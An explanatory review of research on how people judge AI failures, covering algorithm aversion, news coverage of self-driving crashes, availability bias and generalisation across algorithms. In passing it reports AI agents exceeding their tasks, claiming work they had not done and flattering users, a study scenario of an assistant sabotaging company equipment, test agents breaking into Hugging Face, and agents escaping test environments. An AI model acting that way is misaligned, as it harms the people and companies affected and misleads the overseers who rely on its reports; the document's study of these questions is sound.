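One reason may be that people expect only the human to improve. Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found in seven preregistered studies that consumers tend to avoid algorithmic advice because they assume, often wrongly, that algorithms can't learn from their mistakes. They suggest telling people about an algorithm's ability to learn. In the business-school experiment, though, expecting to improve was a poor reason to reject the model, because participants got no feedback during the ten paid forecasts and so couldn't learn from their mistakes either.

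The seven studies support the idea that errors put people off algorithms, but they were designed to explain the effect rather than repeat the original experiments. Broader research on attitudes to algorithms is mixed. Beck and colleagues cite work in which people grew less distrustful with experience. Pesenti and colleagues' participants mostly followed the classifier when it was right and overruled it when it was wrong. They could decide separately for each image whether to trust it.

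Rejecting a good algorithm outright can lead to worse forecasts. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, cite a survey of 240 firms, many of which did not use algorithms for forecasting. The firms that did made fewer errors. Better-run firms may have been more likely to adopt algorithms, so the survey doesn't show how much the other firms would have gained by using them.

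### Rare faults

Many faults are too rare for most users to see. If a tool has a fault that appears at random in 1 per cent of uses, someone who uses the tool 20 times has about an 82 per cent chance (0.99²⁰) of never seeing the fault.

| Times the fault appears in 20 uses | Share of users | Fault rate in their own experience |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 81.8% | 0% |
| 1 | 16.5% | 5% |
| 2 or more | 1.7% | 10% or more |

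The fault rate that users see averages the correct 1 per cent, but most users see no faults and the rest see them at five or more times the true rate. A person would need 69 uses to have an even chance of seeing the fault at least once.

A careful user wouldn't conclude from 20 error-free uses that an AI tool has no faults. Even if it failed 14 per cent of the time, about one user in 20 would see no failures in that many uses.

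People tend to give a rare event too much weight when they read about it and too little when they learn about it from experience. Hertwig and colleagues showed this in 2004 with gambles. Some participants read the possible outcomes and their probabilities, and others learned them by drawing outcomes one at a time. Psychologists call the difference the description–experience gap.

Small samples explain part of the gap. Someone who never sees the rare outcome may ignore it even if she correctly weighs everything she has seen. The remedy for this problem is a larger sample, which an organisation can get by pooling its staff's records. If 1% of a tool's outputs are faulty, 50 people who each use it 20 times will see about ten faults between them, enough for a rough estimate of the rate.

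### Failures of AI agents

AI agents carry out multi-step tasks for a user, such as editing and testing a program. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 73 frequent users of these agents. Each participant read descriptions of five kinds of failure, such as an agent going beyond its task or reporting work it hadn't done. For each kind, they said whether they had experienced it and rated how serious it was, how easy it was to notice, and how willing they would be to delegate again.

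This produced 365 evaluations. Participants had experienced the failure in 187 of them, hadn't experienced it but considered it plausible in 114, and considered it implausible in 64. The table compares ratings of experienced failures with ratings of the others on a five-point scale, adjusted for differences between participants and between failures.

| Rating of experienced failures | Compared with plausible ones | Compared with implausible ones |
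|---|---|---|
| Severity | 0.60 lower | 0.84 lower |
| Ease of noticing | 0.48 higher | 0.34 higher (not significant) |
| Willingness to delegate again | 0.87 higher | 0.98 higher |

Mittal and colleagues liken this to the description–experience gap, but the resemblance is only partial. In the gambling experiments, people often underweighted a rare outcome that they had never drawn. Here, the calmer participants had encountered the failure, and they were rating how serious it was, not how often it happens.

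Selection probably explains some of the difference in how noticeable failures seemed. People can report experiencing only the failures they noticed, which tend to be the easier ones to spot.

The survey also gives direct evidence that how easily people recall a failure can be a poor guide to how common it is. Before reading the descriptions, participants had to recall a time when an agent let them down. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure of the sort the researchers were studying, and together they mentioned 14 of the 23 types. Nobody mentioned excessive flattery or apology, but 13 of the 16 people who later read about it said they had experienced it.

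Across the 23 kinds of failure, how often people recalled a kind had almost no correlation with how many people later recognised it (−0.06). Both measures are rough, because participants were asked for only one example and 14 to 17 people rated each kind. People may also have sensibly answered with the failure that mattered most to them, and such answers are a poor basis for estimating how often agents fail.

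### Whether experience calms people or drives them away

Experiencing a failure may make people calmer because they learn how to deal with it. In Mittal and colleagues' survey, people who had experienced a failure were more likely to propose changing their instructions or checking the agent's work, while those who had only imagined one were more likely to propose restricting what the agent could do. One participant who had discarded an agent's unwanted changes and redone the work called the failure slightly serious, began routinely reviewing changes and was somewhat likely to delegate again. People have good reason to worry less about a failure they know how to catch, although a low severity rating can leave out the effort of checking.

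But the survey recruited only people with experience of delegating to agents, and on average they rated their frequency of use at 4.73 out of 5. It may have missed the people most upset by failures, because they may have stopped using agents.

Suppose 100 users experience a failure. Sixty would rate their willingness to delegate again at 4 out of 5. The other forty would rate it at 2, and they stop using agents. A survey of current users reaches only the sixty, so the average among people who experienced the failure is 4. If users who haven't experienced the failure are a similar mix and predict their own reactions correctly, their average is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 2 = 3.2. The survey would show a gap of 0.8 points, close to the reported 0.87, even though experiencing the failure made no one more willing to delegate.

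Adjusting for differences between participants doesn't fully solve this, because someone who tolerates most failures may still quit over one kind, and the survey would then miss their reaction to it. Mittal and colleagues deliberately recruited frequent users because they wanted people who could recognise the failures, and they recommend repeating the work with other groups.

Research on voice assistants offers some evidence of both reactions. Baughan, Mercurio and colleagues (2023), in *A Mixed-Methods Approach to Understanding User Trust after Voice Assistant Failures*, interviewed 12 users, collected 199 examples of failures and ran a survey. After a failure, people often briefly stopped using the assistant for that task, then resumed. They often rebuilt their trust on simple tasks, such as playing music. This is a sensible way to test the assistant again, because another error would do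 little harm, but success with music is weak evidence that the assistant can handle a harder task.

The kind of failure also affected trust. People were more forgiving when the assistant switched on by mistake or when their own request had been ambiguous. They lost more trust when it kept listening after they had finished speaking, which they saw as a waste of their time.

These interviews have the same weakness as the survey of agent users, because they did not include people who had given up on voice assistants. Baughan and colleagues cite earlier research in which some users abandoned the assistants altogether after failures and others used them only for simple tasks.

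To test whether experience calms people or the wary ones drop out, a firm could survey all its staff before it introduces an agent, log the failures each person sees, and survey everyone again six months later, including those who have stopped using it. If people who saw failures became more willing to delegate on average across the whole group, experience probably calmed them. If the increase appeared only among those still using the agent, dropout would be the better explanation. The firm would also need to compare people doing similar work, because staff who delegate the most will see the most failures and may have been the keenest to begin with.

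## How news of an AI failure changes the perceived chance of another

Most people learn about self-driving car crashes and AI agents breaking into companies' computers only from the news. The manager who turned down a scheduling tool because of another firm's chatbot had used neither product, so his only evidence was the failures that journalists chose to report and he happened to remember. He will misjudge how often AI systems fail if the news coverage, or his memory of it, is unrepresentative.

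### From crashes to stories

Suppose self-driving cars have 20 crashes in 10 million trips, and newspapers report all of them. Human drivers have 4,000 crashes in 1,000 million trips, and newspapers report four.

| | Self-driving cars | Human drivers | Self-driving cars relative to human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crashes per million trips | 2 | 4 | Half |
| Reported crashes | 20 | 4 | 5 times |
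| Reported crashes per million trips | 2 | 0.004 | 500 times |

A reader who counts stories will think the self-driving car is five times as dangerous, though its crash rate is half that of human drivers. A reader who remembers that self-driving cars make far fewer trips, and allows for it, will do even worse. She will think they are 500 times as dangerous, because she has corrected for the number of trips but not for the share of crashes that newspapers report. The number of stories depends on both:

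stories = trips × crashes per trip × share of crashes reported

Suppose self-driving cars make a hundredth as many trips as human-driven cars and crash half as often per trip, but each crash is 1,000 times as likely to make the news. There would then be five times as many news reports of self-driving crashes as of human-driven ones (0.01 × 0.5 × 1,000 = 5). Readers who judged the cars' safety by the number of reports would wrongly conclude that self-driving cars are more dangerous, even if they remembered every report perfectly. They would overestimate the danger even more if self-driving crashes also came to mind more easily than other crashes.

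News coverage of real crashes is also lopsided. *Judging Autonomous Vehicles* (Rachlinski and Wistrich, 2022) quotes the observation that every major news organisation covered the first death involving Tesla's Autopilot, in May 2016, and that none of the other 40,200 US traffic deaths that year got the same attention. Editors had good reason to cover the first death of its kind, but stories chosen for their novelty are a poor sample for estimating a crash rate.

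### German newspapers after a crash

Jelinski, Etzrodt and Engesser (2021), in *Undifferentiated optimism and scandalized accidents*, analysed 359 articles about autonomous driving that five German newspapers and news sites published between May 2017 and October 2018. They classified the tone of each headline and article, counted the arguments for and against the technology, and compared articles from the 14 days after a crash with the rest.

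About 70 per cent of headlines and 74 per cent of articles were neutral in tone, and more articles mentioned an opportunity (59 per cent) than a risk (35 per cent). The tone was more negative in the two weeks after a crash, especially in headlines. The association between a recent crash and tone was 0.23 for headlines and 0.15 for whole articles, on a scale from 0 (no association) to 1 (perfect association). The balance of arguments inside the articles did not change, so people who only skimmed the headlines would have noticed the largest shift. Jelinski and colleagues cite an experiment in which people were less willing to ride in a self-driving car after reading negative headlines than after positive ones.

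Articles published after a crash also contained slightly more technical detail, so readers got better information along with the worse tone.

The number of articles peaked in September 2017, January 2018 and March 2018, and Jelinski and colleagues attribute these peaks to crashes in those months. In March, an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, and a fatal Tesla crash followed five days later. One would expect fair reporting to become more negative after two deaths. The study also counted articles rather than crashes, so it can't show what share of crashes went unreported.

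### Coverage that feeds itself

In *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation* (1999), Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described "availability cascades", in which public concern about a risk reinforces itself. When someone voices a fear, the risk becomes easier to recall and so more believable, which leads more people to voice it. Some of them know little about the risk and assume that the others know more. Others have doubts but hide them because they don't want to seem callous.

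News coverage can grow in a similar way. Suppose each story about a crash prompts another 0.6 stories on average, such as follow-ups and opinion pieces. One crash will then produce 1 / (1 − 0.6) = 2.5 stories. If each story prompts 0.9 more, one crash will produce 10. If each prompts one or more, coverage will continue until something else displaces it.

In the earlier example, if each self-driving crash led to 2.5 stories, there would be 50 stories about self-driving cars and four about human drivers. The reader who counts stories would now think the self-driving car 12.5 times as dangerous, though the number of crashes is the same. Later stories about a crash can contain new evidence, such as an investigator's findings, but they don't report new crashes.

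The German coverage looks more like a series of bursts than a lasting cascade. The number of articles showed no significant trend over the 18 months, so interest apparently fell back after each peak.

### What makes a failure memorable

People see a technology as riskier when it is new, hard to control or potentially catastrophic, according to research since the 1970s that Liu, Wang and Vincent describe in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*. Self-driving cars are new, and passengers can't control them. Details about a victim may also make a crash easier to remember.

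Wong (2019), in *Who Has The Right of Way, Autonomous Vehicles or Drivers?*, compared how victim details and statistics affected 400 British drivers and 200 from Hong Kong. Everyone read an invented news report in which a self-driving car killed a pedestrian named Jordan Brown, who had run into the road. In one version, Brown was wearing a suit, on her way to a job interview and trying to pick up a document she had dropped. The other version described the car's sensors and said that road accidents had fallen by 22 per cent in the six years since self-driving cars were allowed on the road, preventing about 55,000 deaths.

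On a scale from 1 to 5, people rated the safety of self-driving cars at 2.72 on average after reading the version about the victim and 2.90 after reading the version with statistics. The difference was statistically significant, but the version people read explained only about 1 per cent of the variation in their ratings. Their general optimism about technology, which Wong measured beforehand, explained about 12 per cent.

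Even this small effect may not be due to memorable details. The version with statistics gave readers reasons to think the cars were safe, while the other said only in general terms that accidents had fallen, so readers who took the figures seriously should have given higher ratings. Both versions named the victim, so the experiment didn't test whether a name matters. Wong also had no control group without a report, and did not ask anyone how likely another crash was.

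### Blame for identical crashes

People may also remember an AI's failure because it seems worse than the same failure by a person. Rachlinski and Wistrich tested this with 967 judges, nearly all trial judges in the United States or Canada. The judges read about a taxi that hit a pedestrian because glare from a mirrored building had fooled either the driver's eyes or the self-driving car's sensors. They also read that self-driving and human-driven cars had similar accident rates.

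In one experiment, 531 judges divided the fault between the taxi and the pedestrian, who was jaywalking and looking at her phone. In the other, the taxi company had accepted full liability, and 436 judges decided how much it should pay for pain and suffering.

| | Self-driving taxi | Human-driven taxi |
|---|---|---|
| Average share of fault given to the taxi | 52% | 43% |
| Judges who gave the taxi at least half of the fault | 67% | 51% |
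| Average damages | $330,000 | $256,000 |
| Median damages | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| Judges who awarded nothing | 6% | 13% |

The judges may have had good reasons for the difference in fault, since engineers have years to test sensors against glare and a human driver has a split second to react to it. The difference in damages is harder to justify because the injuries were the same, although some judges may have assumed that the self-driving taxi hit the pedestrian faster because it didn't brake. The finding on damages is also less certain, since about 22 per cent of the judges gave no figure and a few very large awards raised the averages.

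Rachlinski and Wistrich list availability as one of six possible causes of the difference, which also include a preference for natural things and a dislike of corporations. They didn't test which was responsible. Availability seems unlikely to explain most of the difference, because the judges assessed a single crash rather than estimating how often crashes happen, and the materials gave them the comparison of accident rates.

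In *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust*, Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) showed 206 people in the UK six road incidents, with pictures. Half the participants read that an autonomous system with an impeccable safety record was driving, and half read that it was an experienced person with an equally good record. Participants blamed the system more in five of the incidents, but blamed the human more in the sixth, which involved passengers who had just got off a bus.

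Zhang and colleagues suspected that people expect a human driver to foresee that bus passengers might cross the road. In a second experiment, with 200 people, they varied the warning signs, such as whether a pedestrian about to step out faced the road or had their back to it. Participants blamed the human more when the warning signs were strong and the system more when they were weak, though the evidence was modest (p = 0.03).

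Participants therefore seem to have judged each driver by what they thought it should be good at. If well-known crashes had simply made people harsher towards self-driving cars, they would probably have blamed the system more in the bus incident too.

In the first experiment, the system got more blame than the human when the incident caused damage or injury, but not after a near-miss. Yet people can learn almost as much about a car's driving from a near-miss as from a crash, because the difference between them is often luck.

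### Wanting more safety

People can also reject a self-driving car without misjudging how often it crashes. Liu and colleagues surveyed 549 people in South Korea and 499 in China, asking some which rates of road deaths they would accept from self-driving cars and others which rates they would accept from human drivers. Half of the Koreans would accept about 10 deaths a year per million people from human drivers, but only 2.2 from self-driving cars. On average across different levels of public acceptance, Koreans wanted self-driving cars to be 5.5 times as safe as human drivers, and Chinese participants wanted them to be 4.7 times as safe.

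The self-driving cars in the earlier example are only twice as safe as human drivers, so someone who knew both crash rates exactly could still reject the cars by this standard.

Liu and colleagues asked 292 Chinese students to imagine a taxi ride with either a human driver or a self-driving car. Both were as safe as the average human driver. Students who imagined the self-driving car trusted it less and found the risk less acceptable. In a statistical analysis, lower trust accounted for the difference in acceptance, while fear and dread did not. This kind of analysis can't prove what caused the difference.

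The students may have doubted that the car was as safe as the text claimed, which would be reasonable for a new technology. They may also have wanted a human in control. Neither would mean that they misjudged how often the car fails, so a survey that finds low acceptance of an AI system is poor evidence that people overestimate its failure rate.

### Public opinion before and after real crashes

AAA, a motoring organisation, regularly asks US drivers whether they would be afraid to ride in a fully self-driving car. The share who said yes rose from 63 per cent in late 2017 to 73 per cent in April 2018, a few weeks after the death in Tempe. It was still 71 per cent nine months later, in January 2019.

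But the Tempe death may not explain all of the increase. The April survey also followed the fatal Tesla crash. The share had been 78 per cent in early 2017, before either death, so fear may partly have been returning to its earlier level.

A later robotaxi crash had no visible effect on AAA's figures. In October 2023, a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco after another car had knocked her into its path, and California suspended the company's permit to operate without drivers. The share of drivers who were afraid was 68 per cent at the start of 2023 and 66 per cent a year later, though a yearly survey would miss an increase that lasted only a few weeks. The share had risen from 55 per cent in early 2022 to 68 per cent in early 2023, and no single crash obviously explains that rise.

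Telling people about crashes can also have little effect. Ohio State University's *Nearly Half the Public Thinks Autonomous Vehicles Are Less Safe* summarises a Morning Consult poll from September 2021, when US regulators were investigating crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot. After pollsters told people about the crashes and the investigation, the share who trusted self-driving cars rose by 1 percentage point, within the margin of error, and the share who lacked trust stayed the same.

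The news may still have affected some people. Some may already have taken the crashes into account, and others may have repeated their earlier answer to seem consistent. Over the longer period from 2018 to 2021, the share of adults who thought self-driving cars were safer than ordinary ones fell from 27 to 22 per cent, but the share who thought they were equally safe rose from 8 to 17 per cent.

### Polls around the Hugging Face intrusion

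Between 11 and 13 July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a website where developers share AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI found on 20 July that its agents had probably carried it out, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026).

No clean comparison of public opinion before and after the intrusion has been found so far. Several US polls from that summer come close, but their timing is wrong.

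The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports two surveys that asked the same core questions about AI, one from 17 February to 20 March and the other from 16 June to 19 July. The second survey ended three days after the disclosure, before OpenAI had connected its agents to the attack, so it would be a useful baseline for a survey later in the year.

Rutgers University's *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes a survey of 5,154 adults between 5 July and 1 August. Overall confidence "barely moved", but that result combines answers from before and after the 16 July disclosure. Researchers could compare the two sets of answers, although people who respond early to a survey may differ from those who respond late.

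Other polls found more negative views than a year earlier. Semafor's *Americans see AI more negatively, poll finds* reported Bentley University and Gallup results in which nearly four in ten adults said AI does more harm than good, up from 31 per cent. A change over a year can't be attributed to one event in July, and people had other reasons for concern. Gallup found that the share who expected AI to reduce the number of US jobs had risen from 73 to 79 per cent.

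### When one story should change an estimate

If a later survey finds that more people expect AI agents to attack companies, that wouldn't necessarily be a bias, because the intrusion is evidence. How much one failure should change an estimate depends on how many chances there were for it to happen.

Suppose a company director thinks there is a 95 per cent chance that agents of a certain kind escape from their test environment once in 100,000 runs, and a 5 per cent chance that they escape once in 1,000 runs. She then learns that at least one agent has escaped.

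| Number of test runs | Chance of at least one escape at the lower rate | Chance of at least one escape at the higher rate | Her new probability for the higher rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 9.5% | 83% |
| 100,000 | 63% | Almost 100% | 8% |

If there were only 100 runs, an escape was about 95 times as likely at the higher rate, so she should become very worried. If there were 100,000, an escape was likely at either rate, so she should hardly change her mind.

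If she also knows that every escape would have made the news, and that only one did in 100,000 runs, she should become less worried than before, because the higher rate would have produced about 100 escapes. A single story can therefore justify either alarm or reassurance. Readers need the number of runs to tell which, and few news reports include it.

The Hugging Face intrusion was also a new kind of failure for many people. Someone who had never considered that agents under test might attack an outside company now knows that they can, and should raise her estimate of the chance of another attack. A security researcher who already expected such an attack has less reason to change his estimate.

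Ease of recall may be distorting people's estimates if a vivid account of a failure changes them more than a less vivid account of the same facts. It may also be distorting them if concern fades as people forget the story, even though nobody has fixed the fault. A justified change should last until new evidence arrives. In AAA's surveys, fear remained almost as high nine months after the death in Tempe, which fits learning somewhat better than a vivid memory that soon faded. But continued coverage could have kept the death fresh in people's minds.

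### Failures that never make the news

Availability can also make people trust an AI too much. Suppose an AI tool processes 100,000 invoices a year and misreads one in 50. No newspaper reports those 2,000 errors, so someone who judges reliability by news stories will think the tool far more reliable than a self-driving car with 20 widely reported crashes in 10 million trips. Each invoice error does less harm than a crash, but a company that ignores the errors may pay for the wrong goods for years.

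People may misjudge how often chatbots give wrong health advice. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) cites a poll in which 32 per cent of US adults had used general-purpose AI tools for health information or advice in the past year. People often lack the medical knowledge to notice a wrong answer, and most wrong answers that they do notice never become news.

Among people who had seen only the usual disclaimer that AI can make mistakes, those who understood language models least tended to trust them most. Unreported errors could help explain this, although Zhou and colleagues didn't test the cause.

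### Base rates as a remedy

If people judge risk by counting stories, the obvious remedy is to give them the base rate. In the self-driving car example, a news report could add that the cars crash twice per million trips, compared with four times for human drivers. Readers could then compare the rates instead of counting stories.

The experiments above suggest that such figures don't remove people's wariness. Readers of Wong's version with statistics still rated self-driving cars slightly below the midpoint of the safety scale. Judges blamed the self-driving taxi more even though the materials said accident rates were similar, and students trusted a self-driving car less even though the text described it as equally safe.

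But none of these experiments measured whether the figures corrected people's estimates of how often crashes happen. A judge can accept that the accident rates are similar and still think the engineers should have dealt with glare. Base rates may be good at correcting estimates of frequency but do little to reduce blame or demands for extra safety.

Readers also couldn't use the figures in Wong's report to work out a crash rate for self-driving cars or compare it with the rate for human drivers. They learned how many deaths the cars had avoided and that this was the second accident of the year involving one, but not how many trips the cars had made.

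A better test would randomly assign people to read a crash story or an unrelated one, and to see the two crash rates or not. Everyone would then estimate crashes per million trips and say whether they would ride in the car. If the story raised estimates only among people who hadn't seen the rates, then showing people the rates would correct the availability bias, even if it made nobody more willing to ride.

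### Specific warnings as a remedy

For errors that are easy to miss, people need to hear about failures that the news leaves out. Zhou and colleagues tested specific warnings in a preregistered experiment with 500 US adults. Of these, 116 saw only the usual disclaimer. The other 384 first read a series of cards, each describing one kind of risk with an example of a bad answer to a health question. Everyone then read the same five health conversations with a chatbot.

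| | Disclaimer only | Specific warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in chatbots for health information (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 2.73 |
| Confidence in deciding when to use them (1 to 5) | 3.97 | 3.85 |

The warnings reduced trust by almost half a standard deviation. Cards about health risks reduced it more than cards about the risks of language models in general. Explaining why the models make such errors had no clear additional effect. Confidence fell slightly, which could be due to chance, but the researchers had predicted a rise.

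Participants seem to have applied the warnings selectively. Their preference for chatbots over ordinary web searches was weaker than the disclaimer group's when they needed answers to medical questions or help living with a condition, but not clearly different when they wanted companionship. This looks more like learning than general alarm, since a factual error matters more in medical advice than in a friendly chat.

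We can't tell whether the lower trust was an improvement, because the experiment didn't measure how much trust the chatbots deserved. It also recorded only what people said about their trust, which can be a poor guide to how much an AI influences them. The disclaimer group skipped the cards, so the other participants had spent more time thinking about AI errors just before they rated their trust.

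The cards may have worked through availability, because each gave people a concrete failure to remember. That could help someone who has never heard of a chatbot giving dangerous advice, but it could also make an already wary person avoid a useful tool. To separate the two effects, researchers could give some people the example, others the chatbot's actual error rate, and others both, then have them all decide which of the chatbot's answers to accept when some are wrong.

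## From one failed system to AI in general

The manager who turned down a scheduling tool because of another firm's chatbot had to judge how often such chatbots fail and whether a chatbot's failure is evidence about a scheduling tool. An easily remembered story could raise his estimate of how often chatbots fail. A colleague who remembers the same story just as vividly might worry only about chatbots, while someone who knows exactly how often chatbots fail can still wrongly expect the same of every other AI system.

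### A failure in another state

Longoni, Cian and Kyung studied this kind of generalisation in *Algorithmic Transference*, which reports 13 preregistered studies with 3,724 participants. They use "algorithmic transference" to mean that people generalise failure from one algorithm to another more than from one person to another.

In one study, 205 online workers read a version of a real news story about a woman with cerebral palsy. Arkansas had recalculated her needs and cut her home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Some participants read that an algorithm had made the calculation, and others read that a person had. They then rated how likely it was that an algorithm, or a person, working for Kentucky would miscalculate. Two more studies used different participants and stories about other benefits.

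| Story | Participants | Expected failure of another algorithm (1 to 7) | Expected failure of another person (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 205 online workers | 5.32 | 4.84 |
| Social security payments | 300 people, representative of the US | 4.81 | 4.30 |
| Unemployment fraud checks | 202 technology workers | 5.30 | 4.78 |

All three gaps were statistically significant and about a third of a standard deviation in size. In a later study, people also generalised more from one algorithm to another than from one brand to another.

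### Why algorithms seem alike

People tend to see members of other groups as more alike than members of their own. Longoni and colleagues think people see algorithms as such a group. In a study of 502 people, participants rated the similarity of algorithms that calculate benefits at 5.60 out of 7, and the similarity of people who do the same work at 4.46. Expectations of failure differed by 0.67 points between the algorithms and the people, and perceived similarity accounted for 0.48 of that gap in a statistical analysis.

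An experiment with 403 people gives stronger evidence because it varied how similar the algorithms seemed. Some participants read that states use different contractors, so their algorithms have very little in common. This information lowered the expected-failure rating for another algorithm from 5.28 to 4.64. The rating for a person was 4.39 without the information and 4.45 with it, leaving a gap of 0.19 points between algorithm and person, which could be due to chance.

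Knowing more about AI did not reduce the effect. In the 502-person study, participants who scored high on a 16-question test about AI and algorithms generalised as much as those who scored low. This is not very surprising, because a person can know a lot about AI without knowing whether Michigan and Arkansas bought the same software. The gap was larger, however, among people who were less comfortable with new technology.

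### Human oversight and benefit claims

Longoni and colleagues also told 304 people about errors in Michigan's disability benefits and asked what they expected in Ohio. After an algorithm's failure, participants rated the chance of wrong calculations at 5.39 if another algorithm would decide alone, and at 4.30 if the algorithm would make an initial calculation and a person the final decision. After a person's failure, they rated the chance at 4.60 for another person.

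Longoni and colleagues conclude that oversight eliminates the transfer. But people may have expected two checks to catch more errors than one, regardless of what had happened in Michigan. Oversight may also have reassured them too much, since in the experiment with altered COMPAS scores, at least a third of the error in a score carried over into the ratings people made using it.

In three more studies, participants said whether they would apply for a public service that used the same kind of decision-maker as the one that had failed. Higher numbers mean more reluctance.

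| Service | Reluctance after an algorithm's failure (1 to 7) | Reluctance after a person's failure (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Disability benefits | 3.15 | 2.63 |
| Cash assistance for families | 3.97 | 2.93 |
| Consumer protection | 4.36 | 3.56 |

If these answers match what people do, one state's faulty algorithm could cost people elsewhere money they are entitled to. But someone who badly needs the money may apply anyway. In the reported analyses, expected failure accounted for only 24 to 30 per cent of each gap. Much of the reluctance may have come from something else, such as not wanting any algorithm to decide one's benefits.

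### The missing control group

Every participant in these studies read about a failure. Without a group that read about none, we can't tell how much the stories changed anyone's expectations.

Suppose people who had read no story would have rated the chance of wrong disability calculations at 5.0 for an algorithm and 4.5 for a person. The Arkansas story would then have raised those ratings by 0.32 and 0.34 points, respectively. People would have generalised about equally from both failures, and the whole gap between the ratings would reflect a lower opinion of algorithms they already held.

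Longoni and colleagues tried to rule this out by telling some participants that 35 to 40 per cent of benefit calculations are inaccurate. But this figure covered all calculations, so participants could still have believed that algorithms make more of the errors. The experiment that stressed the variety of algorithms provides stronger evidence. Learning that algorithms differ from state to state closed most of the gap, which would not be expected if people simply thought algorithms were worse at the job. But the experiment also mentioned contractors who train algorithms for this purpose, which may have made the algorithms sound more competent.

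### Immoral acts

*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) examines "moral spillover", in which one individual's behaviour changes moral attitudes towards a whole group. The study included a control group.

In their first study, 720 people read about a chatbot or human assistant at work. In one version, the assistant installed malicious software on company equipment to have an excuse for falling behind, and this disrupted everyone else's work. In the control version, it installed ordinary software by the usual procedure. Participants then rated how likely chatbot assistants, or human assistants, were to do various immoral things.

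The second study, with 684 people, used the same story but called the assistant Ezal. Participants now rated AIs in general and humans in general.

| Group rated | After the ordinary act (1 to 7) | After the immoral act (1 to 7) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
| Human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

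One immoral act by a chatbot clearly made people think worse of other AIs. In the first study, this effect was somewhat larger for chatbots than for human assistants, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). In the second, the difference was large and significant because participants hardly changed their view of humanity after a human assistant's immoral act.

The effect that Manoli and colleagues call a double standard may come from applying one standard to different amounts of experience. Suppose a woman has worked with 200 people, 40 of whom behaved badly, and has used five AI systems, one of which did. She thinks 20 per cent of each group behaves badly. If she then encounters one more bad case in each group, her estimate rises to 20.4 per cent (41/201) for humans and 33 per cent (2/6) for AIs. Manoli and colleagues themselves suggest that people lack the experience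 with AIs to have stable moral views of them.

Even after reading about the sabotage, participants thought AIs in general were less likely to act immorally than humans in general.

The second study also named the assistant, widened the groups and had each participant rate both humans and AIs, so we can't tell which change stopped the human assistant's behaviour from affecting views of other humans.

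### People who use several AI products

Someone who uses a chatbot, a satnav and a translation app will probably see one of them fail while the others keep working. This should teach her that AI products don't all fail together, and so make her less likely to generalise from one failure.

None of these experiments tested that. Longoni and colleagues' knowledge test did not cover everyday use of AI. Manoli and colleagues recorded that nearly half of their participants owned AI or robotic devices, but their main analyses did not compare owners with non-owners.

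Indirect evidence is mixed. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expect an AI's different abilities to be highly correlated, even after seeing evidence to the contrary. That result concerns the abilities of a single AI, but it suggests experience may correct such beliefs slowly. However, participants in the face-finding experiments did not hold a classifier's past errors against it once they heard it had been updated.

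Researchers could test this directly by recruiting people who use different numbers of AI products and randomly assigning them to read about a failure in one product or about no failure. Participants would then estimate how often their other products fail. If experience helps, the story should have less effect on the estimates of people who use many products, unless those products have something in common with the one that failed.

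### From easy tasks to hard ones

People also generalise from one task to another within a single system. If an accountant can't multiply 7 by 8, her clients have good reason to doubt her tax advice, because nearly everyone who understands tax law can multiply. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024) argue in *Human Learning about AI* that people reason about AI the same way, even though the tasks that are easy for an AI may differ from those that are easy for humans.

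Suppose skilled accountants fail 2 per cent of easy tasks and 40 per cent of hard ones, while unskilled accountants fail 20 and 80 per cent. A failure on an easy task is then ten times as likely to come from an unskilled accountant as from a skilled one, while a failure on a hard task is only twice as likely to. Now suppose good AI systems fail 10 per cent of tasks and poor ones fail 30 per cent, regardless of how hard the tasks are for humans. Any failure is three times as likely to come from a poor system as from a good one. A person who judges the AI as she would an accountant will therefore read too much into its failures on easy tasks and too little into its failures on hard ones.

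Dreyfuss and Raux express the tendency as a formula:

perceived difficulty for the AI = λ × difficulty for humans + (1 − λ) × real difficulty for the AI

If λ is 0, the person correctly judges which tasks are hard for the AI, and if λ is 1, she assumes they are exactly the tasks that are hard for humans.

To test this, they used 414 multiple-choice problems from international school maths tests. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT got 82 per cent of them right, and did about equally well on problems that humans found easy and hard. Yet the 911 people who predicted its answers gave it about a 90 per cent chance on the easiest problems and 65 per cent on the hardest. (ChatGPT has changed greatly since then, so the results say little about which problems newer models find hard.)

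Participants also estimated ChatGPT's chance of solving one hard problem, saw how it had done on a different problem, and then estimated it again. Their estimates fell further if they had seen it fail on an easy problem than on a hard one. The reported regression implies a modest difference of about 5 percentage points between the easy and hard problems used, compared with about 11 points for people predicting another human's answers. *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (2026) cites a similar finding by Papenmeier and colleagues, in which people thought a predictive model was less accurate when it made errors on tasks described as "easy".

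For this version of ChatGPT, the difficulty of the failed problem should have made no difference. But participants couldn't have known that, and it's sensible to assume at first that harder problems are harder for everyone. Dreyfuss and Raux also describe the tendency as a possible result of limited information rather than a simple bias. The experiment doesn't show whether people gave too much weight to the easy failures or too little to the hard ones.

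### All or nothing

A person who judges an AI by a single level of ability tends to use it for everything or for nothing. Dreyfuss and Raux proved that if λ is 1, using the AI for only one of two kinds of task is never a stable choice. If the AI beats humans at that kind, the person concludes that it is more able than they are and gives it the other kind too. If it does worse than humans, they stop using it altogether. Never using it is always stable, because the person then sees nothing that could change their mind.

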